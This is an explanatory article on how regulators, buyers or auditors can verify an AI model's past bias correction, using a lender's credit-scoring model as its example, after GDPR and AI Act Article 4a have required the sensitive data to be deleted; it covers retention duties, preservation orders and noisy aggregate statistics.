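# Auditing past AI model fixes after the evidence behind them has been deleted

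## What a fix claim says and what deletion removes

Auditing a past model fix means checking whether the developer of an AI model corrected a fault in it. The check is difficult when the developer found the fault using sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity or health, and has since deleted the data, as European law often requires. A regulator, a court, a buyer of the company or a new engineering team may want to know years later whether the correction worked. They can then use only what remains: reports and stored statistics, test examples, cryptographic records, training logs, the model itself, or a signed statement.

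Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on loan applications. The model wrongly refuses 12% of creditworthy applicants from the ethnic majority and 20% of those from a minority. After the lender retrains it, the figures are 12% and 13%, so the gap in error rates between the two groups has fallen from eight percentage points to one. The lender measured this on 3,200 majority and 800 minority applicants, all creditworthy. It collected their ethnicity for this purpose and then deleted that data. The old model wrongly refused 160 of the 800 minority applicants and the new one wrongly refused 104, so the improvement amounts to 56 fewer wrongful refusals.

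### Four statements in one

A lender's fix claim, "We fixed it", contains four statements: the flaw existed, the lender changed the model, the change removed the flaw, and the flaw is still absent from the model in use. If a larger bank buys the lender four years later, a sceptical risk officer reviewing the claim could believe one of these statements and doubt the next.

The officer has a reason to test the lender's admission of fault, since a high starting figure makes the repair look better. The officer would want the old model, the 4,000 test applications and each applicant's ethnicity, and would run the model on the applications to check the count of 160. The officer would also want to know how the lender decided who was creditworthy. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so the label for anyone it refused is partly a guess, which may be biased against the minority.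 In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) planted errors of this sort in the training data of seven public datasets by changing favourable labels for the disadvantaged group to unfavourable ones. They found that such errors, combined with inputs that stand in for group membership, could do far more damage than a shortage of examples from that group. The researchers could see the damage because they kept the labels in their test data clean. The lender has no such clean labels, so even a complete archive would not give them to the officer.

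Showing that the lender changed the model is easier. Two model files, the training code and a log with believable dates would provide most of the evidence. They wouldn't show that the change helped minority applicants, because almost any retraining alters a model's parameters, whether or not those applicants benefit.

The claim that the change removed the flaw is a comparison between two models, and it holds only if everything else stayed the same. To check it, the officer needs both models' decisions on the same applicants, with the same ethnicity labels and the same rule for what counts as a wrongful refusal. If the lender drew a new sample for the second measurement, some of the improvement may be due to the change in sample. People also often forget to ask how many retrained versions the lender tried before it reported this one. The number matters because the best of ten attempts on a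 single test set will usually look better than it is.

The last statement is about the present, so old evidence can't settle it even if every file survives. The lender may have since retrained the model, changed the score at which it refuses a loan, or started to attract different customers. The French data protection authority, CNIL, describes this last change as data drift, a growing difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use (*Taking data protection into account in data collection and management*, 2024). So the officer would ask for evidence linking the model the lender tested to the one now running, and then for a new measurement, which would require new ethnicity data if it is broken down by ethnic group.

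### Why the lender needed ethnicity data

The lender had very probably left ethnicity out of the model already, and that didn't avoid these problems. According to an early-2024 article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a European organisation typically doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity. Asking them for consent to collect it seldom helps, because someone who wants a mortgage may feel unable to say no, and consent given under pressure is not valid.

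A model can treat ethnic groups differently even when it has no data on ethnicity. The 2025 paper *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* gives the example of a bank whose system learns from twenty years of loans that people in a certain postcode tend to default. The system was not given data on skin colour, but if the people in that postcode mostly belong to one ethnic group, a rule about the postcode is in effect a rule about the group. An input that carries information about a protected trait is called a proxy. The legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, whom the paper quotes, use the term "redundant encodings", meaning that the data contains the trait a second time in another form.

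The strength of a proxy can be measured with a Bayes factor. If minority applicants make up a fifth of the pool, as in the lender's test set, the odds that an applicant belongs to the minority are 1 to 4. If they make up three quarters of the applicants from one district, the odds for an applicant from that district are 3 to 1. Knowing the address multiplies the odds by twelve, and this multiplier is the Bayes factor. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, builds a test for lenders on this quantity. The test flags an input when any of its values, or any range of them, reaches a set factor. Sharma shows that small groups would be treated badly if an input were flagged only once it made membership 95% certain. Reaching that certainty takes a factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population and about 614 for a group of 3%, so an input could reveal a great deal about a small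 minority and still pass.

Removing the postcode may not be enough either, because several weak proxies can together reveal a protected trait that none reveals alone. Ceccon and colleagues therefore measure proxies jointly, by training a second model to guess the trait from all the other inputs. They score the model by how often it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, describes a fictional agency that looks for fraud among students using their type of education, age, and distance from their parents' home. The agency has to know the students' ethnicity to find out whether these inputs are as neutral as they look. Every method in this paragraph and the last likewise requires data on the protected trait.

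Estimates can serve as an imperfect substitute. American lenders often estimate ethnicity with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which turns a surname and a place of residence into a probability for each group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online loan platform, used such estimates for ethnicity and inferred gender from first names. Sharma notes that the estimates pull a group's apparent share of any district towards its share of the population, so a real proxy can fall below the threshold. The estimates may also overstate a gap if a model penalises certain postcodes and those postcodes are also used to estimate who is a minority applicant. A successor who has only estimates is therefore measuring something slightly different from what the lender measured, and would have trouble telling a gap of one point from a gap of three.

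### Why the data had to go

Three principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matter here. Data minimisation means that an organisation may use only as much personal data as its purpose needs. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Principles of Data Protection*, interprets this to mean that the organisation should not use personal data at all if other means could reasonably achieve the purpose. Storage limitation requires the organisation to delete or anonymise the data once the purpose no longer needs data about identifiable people. Accountability makes the organisation responsible for obeying these rules and for being able to demonstrate that it does.

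Storage limitation allows some flexibility. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says the UK version of the regulation sets no fixed period for keeping data. CNIL accepts that a developer may keep training data for longer to allow audits and measure bias, if documentation or summary statistics would not be enough and the developer keeps only what is necessary and tightens security. Our lender might well keep its ordinary loan records on that basis.

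Ethnicity is special category data, which EU law protects most strictly. The EU's AI Act permits providers, the parties that develop AI systems or have them developed, to use such data to find and correct bias. But as van Bekkum explains, they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. This duty is reasonable. A file that lists 4,000 loan applicants by ethnicity endangers those people if it leaks, and the IAPP article adds the worry that organisations would use the permission as a pretext.

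The duty to delete therefore begins just when the lender first has a fix to prove. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) call the trade-off between minimisation and fairness unacknowledged, and cite research in which cutting back on sensitive attributes made it harder for companies to audit their own products. Under the accountability principle, the lender must be able to show why it collected ethnicity data, how it protected them and that it deleted them. It is much less clear from the principle alone whether the lender must also be able to show, years later, that the gap closed, although the GDPR separately requires personal data to be used fairly.

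### What each loss rules out

Deletion can mean anything from erasing one column of a table to clearing out a whole project, and the consequences differ.

| What is gone | What nobody can do any more |
|---|---|
| The ethnicity labels | Count wrongful refusals by group among the original applicants. Overall error rates remain checkable. |
| The whole test set | Run any model on the people behind the reported figures, or check how the lender chose them and judged them creditworthy. |
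| The training data | Repeat the retraining to see whether it gives the same model, or look in the data for the cause of the flaw. |
| Logs, code and settings | Establish what the lender changed and when, and how many versions it tried. |
| The old model | Measure the "before" figure again, on any applicants, old or new. |

The bottom row deserves more attention than it usually gets. If the risk officer had both models, they could gather a new group of applicants, lawfully obtain their ethnicity, and run both models on them. The results would not reproduce the 20% and the 13%, since the applicants would be different, but they would show whether the new model treats the minority better than the old one did. Without the old model, new data can show only how the current model treats the minority.

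The lender seldom has to delete the model, because the AI Act's deletion duty covers only the sensitive data. The EDPB (2024), the board of the EU's data protection authorities, says an authority may order a developer to erase a model, but it has in mind cases where the developer has broken the law and the order is proportionate. Even then, a milder remedy such as retraining may be available.

Models can absorb personal data from their training, and the EDPB does not assume that a model trained on such data is anonymous; authorities have to judge case by case. If someone could extract a borrower's details from the old model by means reasonably likely to be used, the GDPR applies to the model too, including the storage limitation principle. CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) lists warning signs, among them a large number of parameters relative to the training data and rare or duplicated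 records. A compact credit-scoring model would often show fewer of these signs than a large neural network. A borrower may also ask for erasure from a model that the GDPR covers, and CNIL's default is to retrain the model if the developer still has the training data. The lender could still argue that storage limitation allows it to keep an archived copy, with restricted access and no longer in use, to prove a correction it made for the minority's benefit. A lender that can't produce its old model is more likely to have deleted it in the course of routine data management than because of a legal order.

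### Honest muddle and bad faith

The value of surviving evidence depends on who made it. Some providers are honest but keep poor records. Their engineers did the work, put "12% and 13%" on a slide and moved to other jobs. The slide may still be wrong because someone tested the wrong file, compared two different samples, or tried six versions and reported the best without seeing any harm in it. Ordinary paperwork, such as a dated log or an old email thread, is useful for catching these mistakes because it wasn't written to persuade an auditor and any inconsistencies in it tend to show.

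A different problem arises when a provider has a reason to mislead, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a company valuation that may depend on the fix. Such a lender can write the log afterwards, pick test applicants who make the new model look good, or show the inspector one model and run another. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) warns that a provider that knows an audit is under way can distort the result, "intentionally or inadvertently", and that it can often infer people's sensitive traits for itself and even out approval rates between groups just for the audit. The most awkward request for this provider is for the ethnicity data, but the duty to delete lets it reply truthfully that the law made it destroy them.

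An auditor who arrives four years later usually can't tell whether the slide came from a dishonest provider or an honest one that made a mistake. The provider's own assurance won't settle the question. The EDPB observes that even the formal declaration of conformity under the AI Act, in which a provider states that its system complies with data protection law, may not be conclusive, though authorities can take it into account. Protection against one kind of provider also doesn't carry over to the other. A tamper-proof seal stops a dishonest lender from changing its 13% later, but it doesn't help when an honest lender has sealed the wrong number.

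## What the law requires to be deleted and to be kept

Until July 2026, the exception that let the lender collect its applicants' ethnicity was in Article 10(5) of the AI Act, and only providers of high-risk systems could use it. The Act uses "high-risk" for systems in sensitive fields such as hiring, policing and credit scoring, which includes the lender's model. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved the exception to a new Article 4a and opened it to more organisations. The European Commission's *Article 10*, a page of its online guide to the Act, now marks the old paragraph as deleted.

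*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's amending law, explains the change in a recital. Bias can come from how a deployer uses a system, and it can arise in systems that the Act doesn't class as high-risk, such as a tool that scores applications for public permits. So deployers and the providers of other systems may now also use special category data to look for bias that is likely to endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

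The Commission had also proposed a looser test that would let providers of high-risk systems use the data where this was "necessary". The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, objected in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They asked for the old standard, "strictly necessary", to apply to everyone, and the final law adopts this.

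### The six conditions

Anyone who relies on the exception must meet six conditions, lettered (a) to (f) in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. Condition (a) is that no other data would do the job, including anonymised data and synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real data. Under (b), the lender must put technical limits on re-use and protect the data with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. Under (c), the lender must strictly control access to the data and record who uses it. That record can remain after the data is deleted. Four years later, it might show that an engineer opened the ethnicity file on the day the lender says it ran the test, but it wouldn't show what the engineer found.

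Condition (d) forbids the lender to transmit the data to other parties or give them access. The lender therefore cannot hand the file to an outside auditor before deleting it, which would be the most obvious way to verify a fix. If the bank that bought the lender had sent its risk officer to inspect it before the purchase, the officer would have been an outsider and could not have seen the ethnicity data even if they still existed. An auditor could still write a test for the lender's own staff to run, so that only totals leave the company. Van Bekkum reads the condition as excluding data-sharing platforms, but he thinks a provider may still receive anonymised data from bodies such as national statistics offices.

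Regulators, by contrast, have their own powers to obtain data. The GDPR, which applies alongside Article 4a, lets data protection authorities obtain personal data in an investigation, and the AI Act separately gives its own enforcers access to test data. Condition (d) has no express exception for either power, but a lender that cited it to refuse a regulator access would be using a privacy safeguard to obstruct the people who enforce it.

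Condition (e) requires the provider to delete the data "once the bias has been corrected" or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Suppose the lender sets a retention period that ends on 30 June. If it corrects the bias in March, it must delete the data then rather than wait until 30 June, when it would have to delete the data even if the bias remained. An auditor therefore can't infer from a lawful deletion that the fix worked, because the retention period may have ended first.

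Condition (f) requires the lender to explain, in its record of processing activities, why it strictly needed special category data to detect and correct bias, and why other data would not have been enough. The GDPR requires most organisations to keep this record. In a typical entry, the lender might write that it suspected unequal refusals, that estimates from postcodes and surnames were too rough to test this, and that it collected the ethnicity of 4,000 applicants. Such an entry is some evidence that the lender suspected a flaw. But the lender could comply without recording the 20%, the 13% or any other result, because the condition covers only why it needed the data.

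Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that the European Parliament voted on 24 November 2026 to exempt some companies from keeping this register. The exemption would cover "small mid-caps", companies with up to 1,000 employees that fall within certain financial limits, unless their processing is likely to put people at high risk. The Council, which represents the member states, must still approve it. A company that relies on Article 4a would be unwise to use the exemption, because condition (f) presupposes that the register exists.

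All six conditions also apply to deployers and to companies whose systems aren't high-risk, so they must delete the data on the same terms as the lender. The duties to keep documents mostly apply to providers of high-risk systems, so these other companies will often have to delete the data while little in the AI Act requires them to keep a result.

### When a bias "has been corrected"

The duty to delete depends on when the bias is corrected, but the Act does not define "corrected". Say the lender retrains its model on Monday, tests it on Wednesday and gets 13%, and plans to have a second team repeat the test next month. The bias could count as corrected on any of these three dates.

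On a narrow reading, "correction" means the repair itself, so the data must be deleted as soon as the engineers finish the repair. The argument for this reading starts from the general ban on using special category data, and the EDPB and EDPS say that exceptions to the ban should be narrowly defined. Van Bekkum adds that in EU Court of Justice case law, "strictly necessary" means the least intrusive measure that achieves a precisely defined aim. He also says that the risk of a breach grows the longer a provider keeps the data, and argues that the legislators deliberately included detecting and correcting bias but not monitoring it, so that providers could not keep using sensitive data throughout a system's life.

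On a broader reading, correction includes confirming that the bias has gone. Condition (e) refers to a result, the bias having gone, whereas the legislators could have written "once the provider has taken corrective measures". On Monday the lender has taken a measure, but nobody knows whether the bias has gone. The joint opinion also gives this reading some support, because the two authorities warn that if correction is "unsuccessful or insufficient", the harm may spread to everyone whose data the system later processes. It would be odd to require the lender to delete what it needs to detect such a failure before it has checked for one.

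Neither van Bekkum nor the joint opinion directly addresses confirmation. The wording seems to allow at least the lender's own test on Wednesday. The second team's check is also defensible if the lender planned it from the start, can explain why the first test was not enough, and set a retention period of weeks to cover it. Keeping the file for four years in case somebody asks would be hard to defend on either reading. Condition (e) has no exception for keeping the data for another purpose. Van Bekkum does say that a provider must delete the data after complying with its duty to correct bias "unless the provider has another compatible purpose", but he is describing the GDPR's general principle of storage limitation. A lender might claim that proving the fix is such a purpose, but if that counted, the duty to delete would rarely take effect.

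The Act does not specify how small a gap must be for bias to count as corrected. The lender's gap fell from eight points to one, but the one-point figure is an estimate. With 3,200 majority and 800 minority applicants, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 points either way, so the true remaining gap could be anywhere from 3.6 points against the minority to 1.6 points in its favour. To narrow the margin to one point, the lender would need about 27,000 applicants in the same proportions. Data minimisation favours smaller samples, and van Bekkum suggests that a provider should often test on a subsample. A lender that collects as little ethnicity data as possible will therefore have a weaker basis for declaring the bias corrected.

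The lender itself makes that declaration first, because hardly anyone else may see the data. According to the joint opinion, data protection authorities are the main supervisors of processing under Article 4a. A market surveillance authority, which enforces product safety law, checks whether the provider took proper measures against bias. For a bank, this authority is normally the financial supervisor. The data protection authority could therefore criticise the lender for keeping the data too long, while the market surveillance authority could criticise it for having too little evidence of its measures against bias.

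A technical standard may settle part of this. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for procedures to detect and address bias. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that a draft, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. It will help determine how companies test for bias and what counts as fair under Article 10. If the final version says when a company may treat a bias as corrected, it could give condition (e) a fixed point that the Act lacks.

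Regulatory guidance is also late. The Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. In March, an EU official said the guidelines would not wait for the omnibus (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). The omnibus became law in July, but the two bodies do not appear to have published even a draft by early December 2026. An EDPB legal officer has said the guidelines will cover bias detection and accountability and give concrete examples (Roccia, *A view from Brussels*). It would help providers if one of these examples showed when to delete data and what to record first.

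### What the provider must keep

The AI Act's main retention duty, in Article 18, requires a provider to keep certain documents available to the authorities for ten years after it puts a high-risk system on the market or into service. activemind.legal's *Article 18* lists these documents as the technical documentation, the quality management records, any decisions and change approvals from outside certifiers, and the declaration of conformity.

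Technical documentation is the most useful item for the risk officer. Annex IV of the Act requires it to include, among other things, the main characteristics of the test data, the measures used for potentially discriminatory impacts, test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and a description of relevant changes to the system over its lifetime. A conscientious lender would therefore have a signed page with the result that condition (f) leaves out, including the 20%, the 13% and an account of the retraining. The officer would still be relying on the lender's own account, and could check it against other documents but could not recount the refusals.

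The list includes neither the model nor any dataset, so a provider could comply for ten years and still be unable to produce the old model. The ten years start at the system's launch. If the lender repairs a model in its eighth year, it may have to keep the documents for only two more years, unless the repair is big enough that the law treats the repaired model as a new system.

Other articles of the Act add to this, though most of them give the officer less than their titles suggest.

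| Duty | Who has it, and for how long | What it offers a later auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV) | Provider, ten years from launch | Signed test results and a description of the change |
| Automatic logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, normally at least six months | Traces of the system's use, usually without ethnicity |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider, for the system's lifetime | Performance after the fix, by group only if someone collects new sensitive data |
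| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Provider, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident | A dated account of the flaw in an authority's hands |
| Access to datasets (Article 74) | Provider, when the market surveillance authority needs it | Whatever training and test data still exist |

Article 74 entitles the market surveillance authority to full access to the data used to train and test the system, but it does not oblige the provider to keep that data. If the lender has deleted the ethnicity column under condition (e), the authority gets the test set without it. The authority may also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess the system and the tests it can do with the available data and documents have failed or proved insufficient. Deleting the ethnicity data makes this second condition easier to meet, so the provider may have to give the authority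 its code.

Article 73 could help to prove that the flaw existed. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and refusing loans unequally by ethnicity may be one. If it is, the provider must report the incident and investigate. While investigating, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. It may then make the change without waiting for an official to examine the system, but the lender would have to describe the 20% to the authorities before its engineers changed the evidence. Providers may well dispute whether a gap in error rates breaches the law, and one that decides it does not will file no report.

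Article 72 obliges providers to check that a system continues to comply, but van Bekkum found that the old exception gave them no right to use ethnicity data for this. In his view, it covered only bias in the datasets used for development, not bias in the model itself or bias that arises in use. Article 4a still ties providers of high-risk systems to those dataset rules, but its second paragraph covers deployers of high-risk systems without that restriction. The lender both built its model and uses it, so it can now argue that as a deployer it may collect new ethnicity data and check whether the gap has returned. The second paragraph also states that it creates no obligation to do so.

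A provider can document only what it knows. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for hiring systems built on another company's general-purpose model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they warn that gaps in the model maker's disclosures can prevent the provider from collecting the evidence it needs. If the lender had fixed its flaw by switching to a newer version of a supplier's model, its ten-year file might contain little about what had changed.

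The dates make this worse for fixes made now. Article 4a already applies, because legislators wanted providers to be able to correct bias in preparation for the high-risk rules. The ten-year duty begins on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. The duties on monitoring, incidents and access are in another chapter of the Act, but they also concern high-risk systems and will probably have little effect before then. A lender that corrects its model this winter must therefore delete the ethnicity data, while the rule requiring it to keep a signed test report is still a year away. Systems already in service when the high-risk duties begin are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

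### Between keeping and deleting

The GDPR has some intermediate options. One is restriction of processing (Article 18), under which an organisation stores data but may hardly use them. In principle this suits the problem well, since the lender could store the ethnicity file and open it only for a court or to protect someone's rights. But the right to demand restriction belongs to the people the data describe. An applicant who plans to sue for discrimination can ask the lender to keep their record after the lender no longer needs it, provided they know about the file and ask before the lender deletes it. If five of the 800 minority applicants did so, their records might help them in court but would be too few to calculate an error rate. A data protection authority can also order restriction, if it hears of the matter in time.

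Legal claims are another possible ground for keeping data. The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where an organisation needs the data to bring or defend a claim, and a similar exception lifts the ban on using special category data. A lender that is already facing a discrimination suit therefore has a good argument for keeping its test file, even though condition (e) has no exception for lawsuits. Without a dispute, the argument is much weaker. In its 2018 guidelines on sending data abroad, the EDPB said that the mere possibility of future proceedings is not enough to rely on a similarly worded exception. Almost any lender could be sued one day, so a looser test would let nearly all of them keep their data.

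Anonymisation, the last of the three options, is probably the most practical. The GDPR does not apply to information that no longer relates to an identifiable person. Condition (e) requires data to be "deleted", whereas the general storage limitation principle also allows anonymised data to be kept, so the stricter wording might exclude anonymisation. Van Bekkum thinks a provider may still create anonymised or synthetic data. Austria's data protection authority accepted in 2018 that a company could answer a request for erasure by anonymising the data. A provider that destroys the original file and keeps only truly anonymous figures seems to satisfy the purpose of the condition.

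How much the lender can keep depends on how detailed the record is. The statement that the old model wrongly refused 160 of 800 minority applicants and the new one 104 identifies nobody. A table with one row per applicant can identify people even if it shows only ethnicity, the model's score and the decision. The lender still has its ordinary loan records, and if those contain the same scores to several decimal places, it can match the rows and name most of the applicants. The EDPB has opened its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for public feedback, so the official test may still change. Whether a cryptographic fingerprint of the deleted file is itself personal data is a separate legal question.

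Under condition (a), the lender could use ethnicity data only after concluding that anonymised data was not enough to find the gap and trace its cause. It now wants to use anonymised data to prove that the gap is fixed. This is consistent with its earlier conclusion, because documenting a gap it has already measured takes less detail than finding and explaining an unknown one. The lender would be wise to record this reasoning before it deletes the file.

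### California's rule for employers

California takes nearly the opposite approach in employment. Its Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's regulations on discrimination at work, extended them to automated decision systems from 1 October 2025. Employers must keep the data from such systems, along with applications and other personnel records, for at least four years from the date of the record or of the decision about the person, whichever is later. An older rule requires them to keep data on applicants' race, sex and national origin. If someone files a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the complaint is resolved.

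The 2025 regulations also make an employer's efforts against bias relevant when a worker or applicant brings a claim. The quality and recency of its tests can count, as can the results and the employer's response. An employer that corrected a hiring tool therefore has a reason to keep proof that the correction worked, and a claimant can point out if that proof is missing.

A risk officer in California who audited a hiring tool within the four-year retention period might be able to repeat the original count. But every employer covered by the regulations then holds the kind of sensitive file that the European duty to delete is meant to eliminate. The regulations do not cover loans, so a Californian lender could not rely on them. In other cases, American regulators have ordered companies to delete data and the models trained on them.

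### Orders that freeze evidence

A court or regulator can sometimes stop a deletion. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to look for copies of their articles in ChatGPT's answers. The order included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to erase. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

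OpenAI's general duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the chats it had already set aside. In November the court ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. This was a compromise between keeping full records and deleting them, and it was possible only because the judge had ordered OpenAI months earlier to preserve the originals.

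On 8 January 2026, the European Commission ordered the social network X to keep all internal documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of the year, after users had made Grok produce sexualised images of real people, including minors. The order, made under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, extended an earlier one about X's algorithms. The Commission opened a formal investigation later that month. If X changed Grok in the meantime, investigators could ask for the records of how it had behaved before and what the engineers had done.

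In both cases somebody already suspected a problem while the evidence existed, but nobody outside the lender could see its flaw, because each refused applicant saw only one refusal. The lender may have deleted the file only a few weeks after measuring the 20%, and during that time only its own staff knew there was anything to preserve. If an authority heard of the flaw in time, it would most likely be through a serious-incident report, and the authority would then have to act before the lender declared the bias corrected.

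## Simulated audits with reduced or anonymised data

An outsider will seldom stop the deletion in time, so the lender has to decide what to save beforehand. It could save totals for each ethnic group, a smaller or less detailed copy of the file, or a synthetic dataset that imitates it. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) compared these options in simulated audits. They audited a model with complete data, made the data worse in one way, and repeated the audit to see whether the answer changed. They had in mind journalists and researchers who are refused full access, but someone who arrives after a deletion is in much the same position.

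### How a confusion matrix gives the gap

A confusion matrix is a table that counts a model's right and wrong decisions. For a lender, its four cells count the creditworthy applicants approved, the creditworthy applicants refused, and the same two outcomes for applicants who would not repay. An auditor comparing groups needs one matrix per group. Our lender tested only creditworthy applicants, so it can fill in only half of each matrix.

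| Creditworthy applicants | Approved | Wrongly refused | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, old model | 2,816 | 384 | 12% |
| Minority, old model | 640 | 160 | 20% |
| Majority, new model | 2,816 | 384 | 12% |
| Minority, new model | 696 | 104 | 13% |

The old model's eight-point gap is 160/800 − 384/3,200, and the new model's one-point gap is 104/800 − 384/3,200. Both can be calculated from group totals, without individual applicants' records. Tables of such totals were the only data the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had in the childcare benefits case.

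Other measures of bias use other cells. The statistical parity difference compares how often a model gives each group a certain decision, whether or not the decision was right. The average odds difference combines the gap in that rate among people who truly belong in the category the model predicts with the gap among people who don't. An auditor can calculate both measures from full matrices, but not from the lender's half-matrices, because those leave out everyone who would not have repaid.

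### Two models and three levels of access

Zaccour and colleagues used two public datasets from the United States. The first covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and they trained a model on it to predict who would reoffend within three years. The second contains 221,702 census survey records of people on low incomes in New York State, and the model predicted who had public health insurance. In both cases the simulated auditor looked for racial gaps.

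The researchers trained each model on 70% of the records and kept the other 30%, about 7,750 parolees and 66,500 insurance records, for the audit. They repeated this over 100 random splits. For each measure of bias, they resampled the audit data 500 times to get a 95% interval and treated the interval from the complete data as the truth.

The auditor had one of three levels of access. At the first, the auditor got only a confusion matrix for each group. At the second, they had individual records with race and true outcomes, and either had the model's predictions or could run the model. At the third, they had the records but neither the model nor its predictions, and had to train a replica from a description of the original. A successor who has some data but has lost the old model would be at the third level.

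An audit with worse data could end in four ways: the right reading (the same verdict as the full audit), a false alarm (a gap where there is none), a miss (no gap where there is one), or a reversed finding (the wrong group identified as disadvantaged). The researchers also reported the share of estimates that fell inside the full audit's interval, which is a stricter test. For example, the lender's original gap of eight points has a margin of error of about three, so an estimate of 12 points would fall outside the interval but still lead to the right reading.

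Both models had fairly small racial gaps. To study large gaps, the researchers changed the race labels, assigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group and everyone else to the other group. The results for large gaps therefore come from partly artificial data, and a real model with a large gap might behave differently.

### Adding noise to the totals

The simulated auditor received totals with random noise added. A single exact total usually reveals nothing about any one person, but several together can. Suppose the lender publishes the number of refusals among all 800 minority applicants, and later the number among the 799 who live outside a certain village. Anyone can subtract the second number from the first and learn whether the applicant in the village was refused.

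Differential privacy limits this risk by setting a privacy budget, ε. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. With a budget of 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, so a reader learns little about whether a given person was in the data. With a budget of 10, it is about 22,000, which gives almost no formal guarantee of privacy.

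The Laplace mechanism, which Zaccour and colleagues used, is the standard way to keep to a privacy budget when publishing counts. It adds a random number to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and peaks sharply there, so small amounts of noise are the most likely. The scale of the distribution is the sensitivity divided by ε, where the sensitivity is the most that one person can change the count. For a count of refusals the sensitivity is 1, so ε = 0.5 gives a scale of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8 (√2 times the scale). The lender might then save 163 or 158 instead of 160.

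| Privacy budget (ε) | Typical noise in each count (standard deviation) | Effect on a rate in a group of 800 | Effect on a rate in a group of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28 applicants | 3.5 points | 57 points |
| 0.5 | 2.8 applicants | 0.35 points | 5.7 points |
| 5 | 0.28 applicants | 0.04 points | 0.6 points |

At a budget of 0.5, the noise matters much less than sampling variation. A different sample of 800 minority applicants would have given a figure slightly different from 20%. The standard deviation from sampling alone is 1.4 points, four times that of the noise. The noise would widen the margin of error on the new model's gap only from 2.6 points to 2.7. But for a group of 50, the same noise could hide most worrying gaps.

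Each applicant is in only one cell of a table, so the lender can use the table's full privacy budget for every cell. But every applicant appears in both the old model's table and the new model's, so the lender has to add the two tables' budgets together. Publishing both tables at 0.5 each uses a total budget of 1.

In the simulations, noisy totals from the complete audit sets with a budget of 0.5 always gave estimates inside the full audit's interval. At 0.05, between 63% and 99% of estimates fell inside it, depending on the dataset and the size of the gap. With only 1,000 records, the auditor needed a budget of at least 0.5 to be fairly safe from a wrong reading. Even then, many estimates fell outside the interval. The small sample was probably the main reason, since noise of two or three people changes little in groups of several hundred. The lender has 4,000 applicants, fewer than the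 5,000 or so at which the researchers found very small budgets safe, but a budget of 0.5 looks comfortably safe.

The lender should save the privacy budget along with the totals. In 2022 Meta settled a US government case over discriminatory advertising, and it now has to report how evenly its system delivers certain adverts. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that Meta adds noise to the figures it gives the settlement's outside reviewer but doesn't tell the reviewer what privacy budget it uses. If the reviewer's own measurements differed, Meta could blame the noise, and the reviewer couldn't tell whether noise that large was plausible. If the lender had recorded a budget of 0.5, an unexplained difference of 30 refusals would be very hard to attribute to the Laplace mechanism.

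### Thinner files

A lender might prefer to keep individual records and remove as much from them as it can. In the simulations, these reduced records gave worse evidence than the totals did, and keeping them is legally doubtful if they include ethnicity. The figures below are averages over both datasets, three measures of bias, and small and large gaps. Auditors who had individual records also had the model or its predictions.

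| What the auditor had | Estimates inside the full audit's interval |
|---|---|
| Noisy totals, ε = 0.1 | 95% |
| Noisy totals, ε = 0.05 | 84% |
| 30% of the records | 68% |
| All records, one of 18 input columns missing | 60% |
| All records, six columns missing | 26% |
| 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% |
| 5% of key values missing for that group | 37% |
| Synthetic records | 4% to 9%, depending on the generator |

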